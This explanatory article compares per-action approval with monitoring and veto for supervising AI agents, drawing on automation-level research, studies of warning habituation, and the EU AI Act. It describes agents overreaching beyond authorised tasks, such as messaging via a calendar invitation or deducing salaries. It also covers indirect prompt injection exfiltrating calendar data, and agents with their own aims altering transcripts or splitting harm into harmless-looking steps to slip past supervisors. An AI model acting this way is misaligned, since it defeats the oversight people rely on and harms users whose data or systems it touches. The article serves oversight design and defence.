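# Per-action approval versus monitoring with veto for supervising AI agents

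## AI agents, their actions and the people who supervise them

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking actions through software tools. An agent can edit a file, send a message or make a booking itself, whereas a chatbot answers with text and leaves the person to decide what to do with it. Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models, told the US government that the term has no settled definition yet, and said the common thread is that agents "can determine what actions to take and then take them". Coding agents work in a programmer's files, browsing agents fill in forms on websites, and others handle calendars, inboxes and business records. An action is one tool call that has an effect or discloses something, such as running a command, sending a message or reading a file.

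Some of these actions do harm, so someone must be able to stop them. Under per-action approval, the agent takes each action only after a person approves it. Under monitoring with veto, actions run unless a person who is watching stops them. Approval lets the supervisor block a harmful action before it does any damage, but every request interrupts them, and a person who has approved two hundred requests in an afternoon may no longer be reading them. Monitoring avoids these interruptions, but a deletion or payment may go through before the supervisor reacts. It is disputed which method catches more harmful actions.

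### A coding task, action by action

Suppose a programmer finds that invoices exported late in the evening carry the next day's date. The programmer asks a coding agent to fix this and to push the fix, meaning to upload it to the repository where the firm keeps its shared code. Anthropic's documentation for its own coding agent, Claude Code, describes a Manual mode in which the program stops and asks before most actions that edit files, run shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) or reach the network. Reading files inside the project needs no permission. The task might then go like this:

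| Step | Action | What the programmer gets in Manual mode |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search the project for the code that writes invoice dates | No prompt |
| 2 | Read the file that turns up | No prompt |
| 3 | Change two lines in that file | Prompt with the proposed edit |
| 4 | Run the project's tests | Prompt with the command |
| 5 | Install a package that the tests need | Prompt with the command |
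| 6 | Run the tests again | Prompt with the command |
| 7 | Commit the change, i.e. record it in the project's history | Prompt with the command |
| 8 | Push the commit to the shared repository | Prompt with the command |

That makes six approval prompts, each a request to allow or deny one action, for a two-line fix.

The prompts differ a lot in how much they show about the action. The edit consists of two changed lines, so a programmer who reads them has seen nearly everything that matters. The command that runs the tests may be two words long, but it executes whatever code the test files contain. The push command shows even less, because it looks the same whether the commit contains only the date fix or also a line that copies the firm's passwords to a stranger's server.

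In current versions of Claude Code, terminal sessions start by default in auto mode, where the programmer would probably see none of the six prompts. Edits inside the project go through directly, and a second AI model checks commands instead of the programmer. This model by default lets the agent install packages that the project declares and push to the project's own repository.

Real sessions are often much longer than eight steps; Anthropic describes agents that take hundreds of actions in one session. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that an agent's overseer is typically also its user, who is trying to get a task done while judging whether each step is correct, safe and likely to have later consequences. They argue that the prompts, together with the agent's written reasoning, its plans and the exact inputs it passes to its tools, arrive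 faster than anyone can meaningfully review them.

### Where harmful actions come from

A harmful action can start as a plain mistake. Anthropic gives the example of an agent asked to delete all of last month's emails and all those from one particular sender. The user wants to delete only the messages that meet both conditions, but the agent deletes everything that meets either. Part of the problem is that the agent's interpretation is arguably the better literal reading of the request. *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper adapted from a government filing by the AI search company Perplexity, adds more routine mistakes, such as a recovery routine that repeats an action it has already carried out, or an agent that saves a wrong fact in its memory and relies on it later.

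Overreach is an action beyond what the user's task authorised. Anthropic describes an agent without email access that gets a message to someone by editing the description of a calendar invitation, and another, barred from the personnel system, that works out employees' salaries from budget documents, public information and offer letters in shared storage. Both agents function normally and stay within their technical permissions, but they pursue their assigned goals in ways the user never meant to allow. Anthropic notes that agents are also useful because they find methods nobody specified, and that whether a given method is resourceful or unwelcome often depends on context the agent lacks.

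Other harmful actions start with a third party who plants instructions in content that the agent will read. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. Li and colleagues describe a web page that gets a browsing agent to read the user's calendar and send the entries to an attacker's server. The attack works because language models cannot reliably distinguish instructions they should follow from other text they read. Its effect can also be delayed, because many agents keep notes between sessions, and a misleading note can influence an action long after the document it came from is gone.

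The remaining possibility is that the agent has an aim that neither the user nor an attacker gave it. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026) reports that the US government's request for advice on agent security also covered uncompromised models that still do damage through "misaligned objectives". Anthropic's auto mode blocks by default several actions that would help such an agent, including sending keystrokes to its own control window, altering the transcripts of its own sessions, and launching another agent that runs without human approval. An agent that was only overreaching might also do any of these to get around an obstacle, so they do not prove that the agent has an aim of its own.

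The cause of a harmful action still matters to a supervisor because it affects what the action looks like. Mistakes are not disguised, and many look odd. An attacker has reason to choose actions that look ordinary, as would an agent with something to hide.

A single approval prompt is enough for a supervisor to catch a lot of this, provided that it shows the target of the action. A supervisor who wanted to delete a dozen emails can see that four thousand is too many, and one who asked for restaurant bookings can see that the task doesn't require sending calendar entries to an unknown server. The supervisor can also catch the message in the calendar invitation if the prompt displays the full text and they remember that the agent is not supposed to send messages.

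The salary case cannot be caught this way. The agent had permission to read every one of those documents, each read looks like ordinary research, and only the combination is harmful. Li and colleagues mention an agent that buys from one vendor although another sells the same quality for less. That order looks fine to anyone who did not see the earlier price comparison. The push in the coding task is similar, because the dangerous line would have entered the project several steps earlier. A capable agent with an aim of its own would presumably divide its work into steps that each look harmless.

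Both approval and monitoring can miss harm that is divided among several actions. Approval gives the supervisor a pause but shows them only one action at a time. Monitoring shows the sequence of actions, but the supervisor must remember the earlier steps to recognize the harm, and Mitchell and colleagues argue that current interfaces do little to support working memory.

### Catch rate, base rate and false alarm rate

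Supervisors in either mode can be compared using three quantities. The base rate is the share of all actions that are harmful. The catch rate is the share of harmful actions that the supervisor stops before they do harm, so a late veto does not count. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that the supervisor flags or blocks.

Say an agent takes 1,000 actions and 10 of them are harmful, a base rate of 1%. Four imaginary supervisors answer all 1,000 prompts:

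| Supervisor | Harmful actions stopped (of 10) | Harmless actions blocked (of 990) | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Approval percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 10 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 99.0% |
| Always says yes | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Attentive but jumpy | 8 | 99 | 80% | 10% | 89.3% |
| Blocks at random | 1 | 106 | 10% | 10.7% | 89.3% |

The approval percentage is the easiest figure for a company to read from its logs, but it is a poor measure of review quality. The perfect supervisor and the one who never looks have approval percentages only one point apart. The attentive supervisor has the same approval percentage as the random one but stops eight times as many harmful actions.

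The arithmetic behind this is short. Write *b* for the base rate, *c* for the catch rate and *f* for the false alarm rate. The share of actions that a supervisor approves is then

1 − *bc* − (1 − *b*)*f*.

Since *c* cannot exceed 1, the term *bc* cannot exceed *b*. If 1% of actions are harmful, a reviewer who catches all of them has an approval rate only one percentage point lower than a reviewer who catches none, given the same number of false alarms. Nearly all other variation in the approval rate comes from false alarms. A 99% approval rate is therefore compatible with excellent review and with no review at all. Distinguishing them requires knowing which actions were harmful, which logs of ordinary use seldom record.

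A low base rate also makes the attentive supervisor's job harder. Of the 107 actions this person blocks, 8 are harmful, or about one in thirteen. Li and colleagues raise the same problem for software that scans an agent's inputs for attacks, where even a small false alarm rate means that most alarms are false if harmless inputs vastly outnumber malicious ones. If a person has to look into each alarm, the false ones use up attention that the real cases need.

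### What companies and researchers proposed in 2026

Much of the public argument took place in responses to a request from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In January 2026, the center asked for advice on the security of AI agents, with a deadline of 9 March (Federal Register, 2026). It received more than 80 substantive replies. In *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, published by NIST, Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) found wide agreement that agents bring new security threats and that worry about these threats is holding back adoption.

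Perplexity and Anthropic, which both sell agents, have acknowledged that frequent approval prompts can lead users to approve requests without careful review. In Perplexity's filing, Li and colleagues proposed letting users set a risk threshold, so that the agent asks only about actions above it, and adding periodic summaries of what the agent has done. Anthropic used the term "consent fatigue" for users' habit of clicking through prompts until the control no longer works as a check. It also argued that if every action needs approval, the person might as well do the task directly. It still wants to keep per-action approval as a backstop, but to move most of the user's attention to reviewing a plan before work starts, to irreversible actions, and to questions the agent raises when it is unsure. In Anthropic's own research, Claude asked such questions on 16.4% of turns in the hardest tasks,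 over twice as often as in the simplest. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always stop at the right moments. Such questions also seem least likely to help when an agent is following planted instructions or an aim of its own, because it may not be unsure of anything.

A company that sells an agent has an interest in saying that approval prompts work badly, because fewer prompts make the agent more pleasant to use. That is a reason to discount the claim somewhat, but Mitchell and colleagues, who are critical of how the industry builds agents, also describe fatigue from approval prompts.

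Microsoft argued in its filing that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a human reviewer. It gave the example of AI approvals, a feature of its Copilot Studio product. According to Microsoft, the feature applies a firm's own rules to requests in an approval workflow and approves or rejects them automatically, while still letting people oversee and finalise critical decisions. Approving business requests under written rules is very different from supervising an agent that can delete a database, so the example does not show that the method would work for such agents. Wallsten and Oh Lam found that ServiceNow, Docusign, Intuit and Okta also called in their filings for human oversight that scales with the stakes. Docusign described a scenario in which a million-dollar contract renewal goes through without a checkpoint.

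An international group took a similar position after a scientific meeting on AI safety in Singapore in May 2026. Its more than 100 contributors came from 13 countries and included AI developers, government safety institutes and academics. They think people cannot approve each action once agents carry out long, complex sequences of actions. They want people to make decisions at defined points, which depend on how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. They would combine approval at those points with live monitoring, batch reviews and help from other AI systems. Approval requirements could loosen as an agent proves reliable.

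Hardly anyone in this debate defends a prompt for every action, but they disagree about what should replace it. The proposals from Perplexity, Microsoft and the Singapore group all need a person or program to estimate an action's risk before a supervisor sees it. Estimating risk one action at a time will miss the salary case, where no single read is risky enough to trigger a prompt. Either a person monitors the actions below the threshold or no one does. Mitchell and colleagues doubt that a person monitoring the agent will do much better than one tired of approving prompts, because people who rarely need to intervene lose track of what the system is doing and so are badly prepared to step in.

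## Approval, veto and the forms between them

Most of the proposals from 2026 mix approval with monitoring. Which of the two applies to a given action can be determined by what happens if the supervisor does nothing. Under per-action approval the action waits, and under monitoring with veto it runs. If the supervisor leaves for an hour, an agent that needs approval will still be waiting at its next prompt, while a monitored agent will have done an hour's work, good or bad.

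Todoist's *Add Human in the Loop to your automation*, a help page for a to-do list app, describes a simple case of approval. Before a bulk deletion, such as deleting 12 completed tasks, the automation pauses and prompts the user for confirmation. It takes no further action until the user answers, so never answering has the same effect as refusing.

Approval therefore protects well when the supervisor is absent, but much less when the supervisor clicks yes without reading, because the click lets the action go ahead.

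### Ten levels of automation

The distinction is much older than AI agents. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of how people remotely operate underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, set out ten ways of dividing a decision between a person and a computer. Researchers usually cite a condensed version of its three-page table, which Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) reprinted in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*. The table below paraphrases the levels and adds a right-hand column that applies the test of inaction.

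| Level | What the computer does | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Nothing happens |
| 2 | Offers the full set of options | Nothing happens |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Nothing happens |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Nothing happens |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Nothing happens |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts | The action runs |
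| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The action runs |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | The action runs |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | The action runs |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person | The action runs |

The answer changes only once, between levels 5 and 6. Per-action approval is level 5. Monitoring with veto is harder to place, because at level 6 the computer announces an action and waits before running it, but an agent that works without prompts often doesn't wait. Its command appears on the screen as it starts to run, which is closer to level 7 with an interrupt key added. Whether the supervisor can still prevent the harm depends on the veto window, the time between an action becoming visible to the supervisor and its harm becoming irreversible. Part of that window may come before the action runs, as at level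 6, and it may stay open long afterwards if someone can undo the action.

Johnson and colleagues think that designers have expected too much of the scale. The title of the original table limited it to "a single elemental decisive step", but later researchers applied it to whole systems. This is difficult with an agent like Claude Code, which in Manual mode reads project files without asking (level 7) but needs permission to push a commit (level 5), and so changes level within a minute. It makes more sense to assign a level to each kind of action than to the agent as a whole.

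They also noticed a gap at level 6. In the fuller 1978 wording, the computer informs the person "in plenty of time to stop it", which implies that the person is monitoring the computer as it works. But the list of functions that Sheridan and Verplank used to describe each level includes approving and starting an action but not stopping one, which a person supervising an agent by veto must be able to do.

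Johnson and colleagues also object that the levels do not form a clean ranking of power. Whoever filters a list of options may have more influence than whoever picks from it, if the picker has no other way to learn what the options were. Similarly, a supervisor who answers an approval prompt after seeing only the agent's own summary has the final say, but the agent has chosen what information the supervisor sees.

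### Management by consent and management by exception

Aviation researchers call these arrangements "management by consent" and "management by exception", which Cummings and Mitchell's *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* equates with levels 5 and 6 respectively. In the paper's simulator, one operator supervised four armed drones on a mission against enemy air defences. In the most automated version, the computer armed and fired the weapons itself once the rules of engagement allowed it. Up to 30 seconds before each of these actions, a yellow box for arming or a red box for firing appeared beside that drone's timeline, and the operator could use it to veto the action. Under management by consent, the drone would have waited for the operator's approval before firing.

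Writers on AI more often speak of a human "in the loop" or "on the loop". *Human in counterfactual loop*, an entry on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, describes a system with a human in the loop as one that does what a human tells it to. This is stricter than approval, where the agent proposes the actions. The entry defines a human on the loop as someone who oversees a system and may override it, which matches monitoring with veto.

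"Management by exception" also has an older meaning. In *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, Dekker and Woods trace the idea to industrial management in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Frederick Taylor advised in 1911 that a manager should receive only condensed reports, which an assistant had already searched for unusually good or bad results. Taylor's manager therefore sees what the assistant picks out, unlike the drone operator, who gets a box for every shot. If the person supervising an agent looks only at actions that software has flagged as suspicious, they cannot catch anything the software missed. Monitoring with veto, as defined here, means the person can see all the actions.

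A supervisor who sees every action must still decide which ones deserve a veto. Dekker and Woods distinguish an anomaly, which is a departure from what people expected, from an exception, which is a judgment that whoever is in charge of the problem is handling it badly. In the coding task, a failing test is an anomaly, and the agent will normally deal with it. If the agent does so by deleting the test, the supervisor can judge that it is handling the problem badly, and that judgment is an exception.

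### Countdowns, standing permissions and late reviews

A prompt that approves an action when a countdown ends is a form of veto, because the action runs unless someone stops it. If the prompt instead refuses the action when time runs out, it is approval with a deadline. AI Design Patterns' *Time-Delayed Execution*, an anonymous design guide, recommends the veto form for high-impact agent actions, with countdowns from five seconds to several minutes, and credits Gmail's Undo Send with making the pattern popular. It rates such countdowns as often more trustworthy than confirmation boxes. That seems plausible for someone who notices a wrong attachment just after pressing Send, but an agent's supervisor did not write the email and may not be looking when the countdown starts.

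When a supervisor approves an action with an "always allow" button, later actions that match the resulting rule run without a prompt. The supervisor is then only monitoring those actions, or not supervising them at all if they have stopped watching, which seems likely because people press the button to avoid interruptions. The broader the rule, the more the agent can do without approval. For example, a rule that allows the project's test command also allows any code later added to the test files.

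When a supervisor approves a whole plan, the actions in it then run by default. A plan shows the actions together, which might expose a combination like the one in the salary case. But the agent writes its plan before it has read the web pages and files that might contain planted instructions. Software could compare each action with the plan and request approval for any that depart from it, but departures it failed to recognise would still run without approval.

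Some stop buttons take effect only between steps, so the supervisor can veto the next action but not the current one. This makes little difference if the current action is a payment that takes a fraction of a second, since nobody could have stopped it halfway. It matters more when a single step is a script that deletes 10,000 customer records over five minutes. If the supervisor presses the button after ten seconds, the script still deletes the rest. Stopping in the middle of a step has risks too. If a script is interrupted while moving records between two databases, some of them may end up in neither.

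Review after the fact is a slow veto only if the action can still be undone when the reviewer sees it. Magical's *Human intervention and review*, a help page from a company that sells agents, describes a setting in which the agent acts immediately and a person reviews its logged decisions within a set time. The page suggests asking whether catching a mistake within 24 hours would be soon enough. It may well be for an order of supplies that the vendor has not yet shipped, because the reviewer can cancel it. If the goods have shipped and the vendor takes no returns, the review is an audit, which might prevent the next mistake but cannot stop this one.

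The Arbital entry proposes a stranger hybrid. Each time the system wants to act, there is a very small probability that it consults a person and waits for an answer. Otherwise, it does what it predicts the person would have told it to do. The person can directly stop a harmful action only if the system asks about it. All other protection depends on the system being willing and able to predict a refusal and abide by it, which offers little reassurance if the worry is that the system has its own aim.

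### What must go right in each mode

A supervisor stops a harmful action only if several things go right in a row. Under approval, the action has to trigger a prompt, the person has to attend to the prompt, and they have to recognise the harm. This gives

catch rate under approval = *p* × *a* × *r*,

where *p* is the share of harmful actions that trigger a prompt, *a* is the chance that the person attends to such a prompt, and *r* is the chance that an attentive person recognises the harm.

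Under monitoring, there is no prompt to wait for, but there is a time limit:

catch rate under veto = *w* × *q* × *s*,

where *w* is the chance that the person is watching at that moment, *q* is the chance that someone who is watching recognises the harm, and *s* is the chance that someone who has recognised it stops the action within the veto window.

These formulas are a simple way to compare the two modes and do not come from an established theory of supervision. Each factor is conditional on the ones before it, so *a* is the share of prompts for harmful actions that the person attends to, which may be quite different from the share for all prompts. A programmer who skims familiar commands and reads strange ones will have a higher *a* for a clumsy mistake than for an attack disguised as a routine push.

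The approval formula also assumes that a supervisor who recognises the harm will reject the action, and that the action they judged is the one that would run. The second assumption can fail when an agent works by clicking on a screen. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing Computer-Use Agents* that even a short delay can leave such an agent acting on a screen that has changed since it last checked. Waiting for approval adds a delay, and if a window moves during it, a click approved for one button may land on another.

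Only the veto formula has a factor for timing, *s*. Since *s* cannot exceed 1, monitoring can catch more than approval only if *w* × *q* is larger than *p* × *a* × *r*. This can happen when many harmful actions trigger no prompt, when the person is so tired of prompts that *a* has fallen sharply, or when the harm is visible only across a sequence of actions, as in the salary case. The advantage must also be large enough to make up for the vetoes that come too late.

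The last two factors of the veto formula also work against each other. Dekker and Woods describe a trade-off between gathering evidence and intervening in time. A supervisor who waits will judge the situation more accurately, but by then it may be harder or impossible to correct. They cite a 1976 report on newly automated steel plants, where supervisors often could not tell whether to intervene. The supervisors were unsure how their actions would interfere with the automatic correction of faults, and frequently left the faults to escalate. People who supervise agents face a similar choice, since an agent that runs a wrong command may well notice and repair the damage itself. With approval, the supervisor can investigate for as long as they like, but this holds up the work.

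Neither formula includes false alarms. If every action triggers a prompt, a supervisor who refuses them all would have a perfect catch rate, but the agent would get nothing done.

### A deleted file, a sent email and a bank transfer

A veto is much more likely to succeed if someone can reverse the action. Suppose an agent deletes a project folder at three in the afternoon, and the firm keeps each night's backup for 30 days. The supervisor can restore the folder as it stood the night before, so the veto window for those files is about a month and *s* is close to 1. *w* is also higher, because the supervisor does not need to be watching when the deletion happens. Anything written earlier that day is unprotected, as are all the files if the agent can delete the backups too.

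For a sent email the window is much shorter. Suppose the agent's email tool holds each message for ten seconds before sending it. The supervisor needs four seconds to notice the message, five to read it and two to press cancel, so the veto comes a second too late. With a thirty-second delay, the same supervisor easily cancels in time. The longer delay raises *s* from 0 to 1 without making the supervisor any more alert. Once the email has arrived, a second message can correct a wrong meeting time, but it can't undo the disclosure of a list of salaries.

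How well a veto works on a bank transfer depends largely on the type of payment. If the agent schedules the transfer for the next day, the supervisor can usually cancel it that evening. An instant payment reaches the other account within seconds, and recovering the money then depends on the banks and the recipient. If the recipient is a fraudster who has already moved the money, *s* is close to zero however quickly the supervisor reacts.

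Under approval, these deadlines don't matter, because the action has not yet run. Asking first therefore helps little with the backed-up folder but a great deal with the instant payment. Reversibility helps under approval too, since a person who approved the deletion without reading the prompt can still restore the folder.

The same kind of action can be more or less reversible depending on how the agent carries it out. Chen and colleagues note that two ways of giving an agent control can look equally capable but differ greatly in how easily someone can undo the results. On many computers, a file deleted through the desktop goes to a bin, but a typed command deletes it permanently. A firm can therefore lengthen the veto window by changing the agent's tools, without demanding more of the supervisor's attention.

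### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk, but it mostly leaves open whether people should approve or monitor. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to monitor the system for anomalies and to disregard, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that halts it "in a safe state".

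The safe-state requirement is relevant to stop buttons that work only between steps. A button that cuts off a database transfer halfway may be fast but fail to leave the system in a safe state. Waiting for the step to finish may protect the database, but the stop may then come too late for the customer. The article sets no time limit, so it guarantees no minimum veto window.

Article 14 does require approval in one case. When a system identifies people remotely from their biometric data, nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The two-person rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

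The article requires that overseers can remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely automatically on a system's output. A provider could meet this duty without showing that anyone relies on the system less or catches more errors. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a journal article on the legal implications, criticises the focus on providers for not adequately addressing design and context as causes of the bias, and discusses how difficult the duty is to enforce. Awareness also seems a weak remedy for approval fatigue, since people may know that they have stopped reading the prompts.

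None of these requirements apply yet. The EU postponed them in July 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), Article 14 applies from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as software that filters job applications, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk because they fall under EU product safety law, for instance as part of a medical device. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A coding agent that corrects invoice dates would probably not count as high-risk.

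## Habituation to warnings and permission requests

In the formula for approval, *a* is the chance that a person attends to a prompt for a harmful action. The best-studied reason to expect *a* to fall with use is habituation, in which people respond less to a stimulus that keeps recurring without consequence, as when they stop noticing a ticking clock.

Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, draw on a standard psychological account of habituation. When someone first sees a warning, the brain forms a model of it. The next time, the brain unconsciously compares the warning with that model and responds less if they match. The person then relies on memory instead of reading. If the person doesn't see the warning for a while, the memory fades and part of the response returns. A warning that looks new gets attention again, but one that resembles the remembered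 warning may not, even if the person has never seen it before.

They tested this by scanning the brains of 15 people at the same time each day for five days. Each day the participants saw 40 security warnings four times each, mixed with pictures of ordinary software, and rated how severe the warnings were. An eye tracker counted fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one spot. With each repeat of a warning on the same day, participants made about 0.25 fewer fixations. Three repeats therefore reduced the count by about 0.75, and a night without warnings restored roughly half of that. The average fell from 9.1 fixations on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth. Activity in the brain's visual areas also fell with repetition.

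Tiredness would also make people look less, so the researchers added 20 software pictures each day that nobody had seen before. Tiredness should weaken the response to everything, but habituation weakens it only to repeated images and ones that resemble them. A supervisor who is habituated rather than tired may therefore still notice a prompt that looks unusual.

### Spread to prompts that look alike

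In *The Fog of Warnings* (2019), Vance, Eargle and colleagues recruited 600 people online to sort pictures of Batman into cartoons and photographs. After each picture, a harmless notification reported their score, and they had to click to continue. Each person also got one browser security message. Half saw it after the first picture, before any notifications, and the rest saw it after the fifteenth, when they had dismissed 14 notifications.

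One of these messages asked for access to the user's location and looked much like the score notification. The odds of clicking through it were 2.6 times as high in the later position, or about 46% of people instead of 25%. Click-through rose less for a request to install a browser add-on, which also looked similar, and the rise only just passed a lenient statistical test. It did not change significantly for two messages that looked quite different, one about saving a program and the other about opening a spreadsheet with macros.

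Participants who saw a picture of a yellow duck instead of a security message responded about as fast after 14 notifications as at the start, which is evidence against tiredness as the explanation. Practice is harder to rule out, because by the fifteenth picture people had learned where and when to click, which the researchers concede could explain some of the faster responses.

The same five researchers later published two field experiments and another brain imaging study under the same main title, *The Fog of Warnings* (2025). They again found that habituation to ordinary notifications carries over to security warnings, but less so if the warnings look different or require a different kind of response. They also argue that this carryover can affect people who can consciously tell notifications and warnings apart. The new results support the earlier ones but don't come from an independent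 team. An agent that uses the same box for every request, from running tests to deleting a database, creates the conditions for this carryover.

### Three weeks of installing apps

Because fixations do not show whether people make worse decisions, Vance and colleagues also built an app store for their 2018 study. For three weeks, 102 students used their own phones to install and rank three apps from the store each weekday. Before each installation, they saw a list of the permissions the app requested. The researchers had told them to reject any app that requested one of four permissions, such as deleting their photos or charging purchases to their credit card, and had warned that they could lose course credit for reviewing too many such apps.

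Among students whose permission lists always looked the same, the catch rate (the share of risky apps they rejected) fell from 87% to 55%. The conditions were fairly easy, since the students saw fewer than five lists a day, compared with six prompts in the coding task, and more than a third of the lists contained a forbidden permission.

The other students saw the list in a different design every time. The researchers had made 16 designs, half of them animated, and introduced a new set of four every four days. This group also started at 87% but ended at 76%, so the changing designs prevented about two thirds of the decline. The experiment ended after 15 weekdays, too early to tell whether the advantage would last for months. The analysis covers only risky apps, so it does not rule out that the changing designs also made students reject more harmless ones.

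Students who installed risky apps suffered no harm, and the researchers acknowledge that the students may have learned that the warnings did not signal real danger. But both groups had the same chance to learn this, and the group that saw changing designs still rejected far more of the risky apps. Habituation explains that difference better than such learning does, unless the students took each new design as a sign of new danger.

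### Other reasons people click through

Many people who ignore a permission request never paid attention to it in the first place. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) studied phones that listed an app's permissions just before installation. They surveyed 308 Android users, and 17.5% said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. They also watched 24 people install a coupon app. Four looked at the permissions, ten did not look but knew about them, and ten did not know the list existed. Two of those last ten had mistaken the screen for legal terms.

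The clearest signs of habituation came from three people who said they used to look at permissions but had stopped, and a fourth who had gradually stopped worrying about location access because so many apps asked for it. These four people are a small part of the sample, so the 17% shouldn't be read as a measure of habituation. Comprehension was also poor. Only 3% of the people surveyed could correctly answer three questions about what permissions allow, so both *a* and *r* in the approval formula were low.

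A fifth of the people Felt and colleagues interviewed both knew about permissions and understood them reasonably well. The researchers saw some hope in this, because these people could warn others in app reviews. Such warnings would not help much with agents, because thousands of people may install the same app, but usually only one person sees the prompt for a particular agent action.

The timing of a warning also affects whether people heed it. Schneier's *Research on the Timing of Security Warnings* describes work by Brigham Young University and Google Chrome engineers in which up to 90% of people disregarded warnings that appeared while they were typing, watching a video or uploading files. The researchers blamed the difficulty of doing two things at once, which can affect even the first warning a person sees. Users could disregard an agent's permission request for the same reason if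 it arrives while they are busy.

Some people notice a warning and go ahead anyway. CybSafe's *Don’t work. Can’t work?* summarises an experiment by Krol and colleagues in which 120 people were testing an online tool when a warning about a PDF download appeared. All of them noticed it, but 81.7% still downloaded the file. Of those who did, 56% later said they had ignored the warning because they saw warnings every day. A more conspicuous design would not have helped much, because everyone had already noticed the warning.

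### 25 million browser warnings

Results like these gave many security researchers a low opinion of warnings. Akhawe and Felt (2013) tested that opinion against ordinary browsing in *Alice in Warningland*, using 25.4 million warnings that people saw in Firefox and Chrome between late April and early July 2013. The table gives the percentage of warnings that people clicked through to reach the website.

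| Reason for the warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| The site may infect the computer | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| The site may be a fake that steals passwords | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| The browser cannot verify the site's security certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most people obeyed each of these six warnings except Chrome's certificate warning. Earlier laboratory studies of a similar Firefox certificate warning found that 55% to 80% of participants clicked through it. In one of those studies, more than 40% of participants said that the laboratory had influenced them, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task.

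Chrome users clicked through certificate warnings about twice as often as Firefox users, but the design of the warnings probably explains only part of the difference. By default, Firefox remembered a site that the user had accepted, while Chrome showed the warning again on every visit. Someone who turned back from one faulty site but clicked through to another on nine visits would have a clickthrough rate of 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome. Chrome also did not let people bypass the warning on certain important sites, such as PayPal. Akhawe and Felt estimate that this could account for up to 15 of the 37 percentage points between the browsers.

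Extra clicks did not seem to deter people much. Chrome's warning about infected sites took two clicks to bypass and Firefox's took one, yet Chrome users went ahead more often. About 85% of people who opened Firefox's final confirmation box for certificate errors confirmed. This suggests that people decide once and then click as often as they have to, so asking users to confirm an agent's permission request a second time may do little to make them reconsider.

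There were also signs of habituation. People clicked through 81.8% of Chrome's most common certificate warning, for an issuer the browser did not trust, and through about half of these warnings within 1.7 seconds. They clicked through 57.4% of warnings for expired certificates, which were less than a third as common, and took 2.7 seconds to click through half. But regular visitors to a site with an untrusted issuer see the same warning every time and may have good reason to expect it, whereas an expired certificate is a surprise. The data cannot separate habituation from informed choice.

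Both browsers have changed a great deal since 2013, so these percentages are a poor guide to how often people click through today. They still show that people don't ignore every warning. People obeyed one kind more than nine times in ten and another less than one time in three. Warnings about infected and fake sites were almost never wrong, while many certificate warnings came from badly configured but harmless sites.

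### When ignoring a prompt is rational

People may be right not to read warnings if nearly all of them are false alarms. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argues that users reject security advice because following it takes more effort than it saves. Suppose an attack hits 1% of users each year and each victim spends ten hours recovering. The average loss is six minutes per user per year, or about one second a day. Advice that takes more than a second a day to follow therefore wastes more time than the attack, even if it works perfectly. As far as Herley could determine, every certificate error that users saw was a false alarm.

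This argument shows that neglecting warnings can be sensible, but not that people neglect them because they have worked this out. In the app store experiment, both groups faced the same stakes, yet a change in appearance made a 21-point difference. People also seem to weigh false alarms imperfectly. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee found that when harm was unlikely, people did not lower what they would pay for a warning signal enough to reflect the rising cost of false alarms.

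The same calculation works for agents. Let *h* be the share of prompts that are for harmful actions, *r* the chance that a reader recognises the harm, *L* the working time lost if the action runs, and *t* the time it takes to read a prompt. Reading saves time on average if

*h* × *r* × *L* > *t*.

This example assumes that reading a request takes five seconds and catches 80% of harmful actions. The losses below are made up, but they show how much depends on what the agent can destroy.

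| What the agent destroys | Working time lost | Reading pays if at least |
|---|---|---|
| A folder with a backup | 10 minutes | 1 prompt in 96 is harmful |
| A day's work with no backup | 8 hours | 1 prompt in about 4,600 is harmful |
| A customer database with no backup | 500 hours | 1 prompt in 288,000 is harmful |

Herley's argument therefore applies fairly well to actions that are easy to undo, but it mostly fails for the database, where reading the request is worth the time even if harm is extremely rare.

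A supervisor is unlikely to learn this from experience. If approving one prompt in 4,600 would destroy a day's work, a supervisor has about an 80% chance of seeing no harmful prompts in their first 1,000, and by then answering prompts without reading them will seem harmless.

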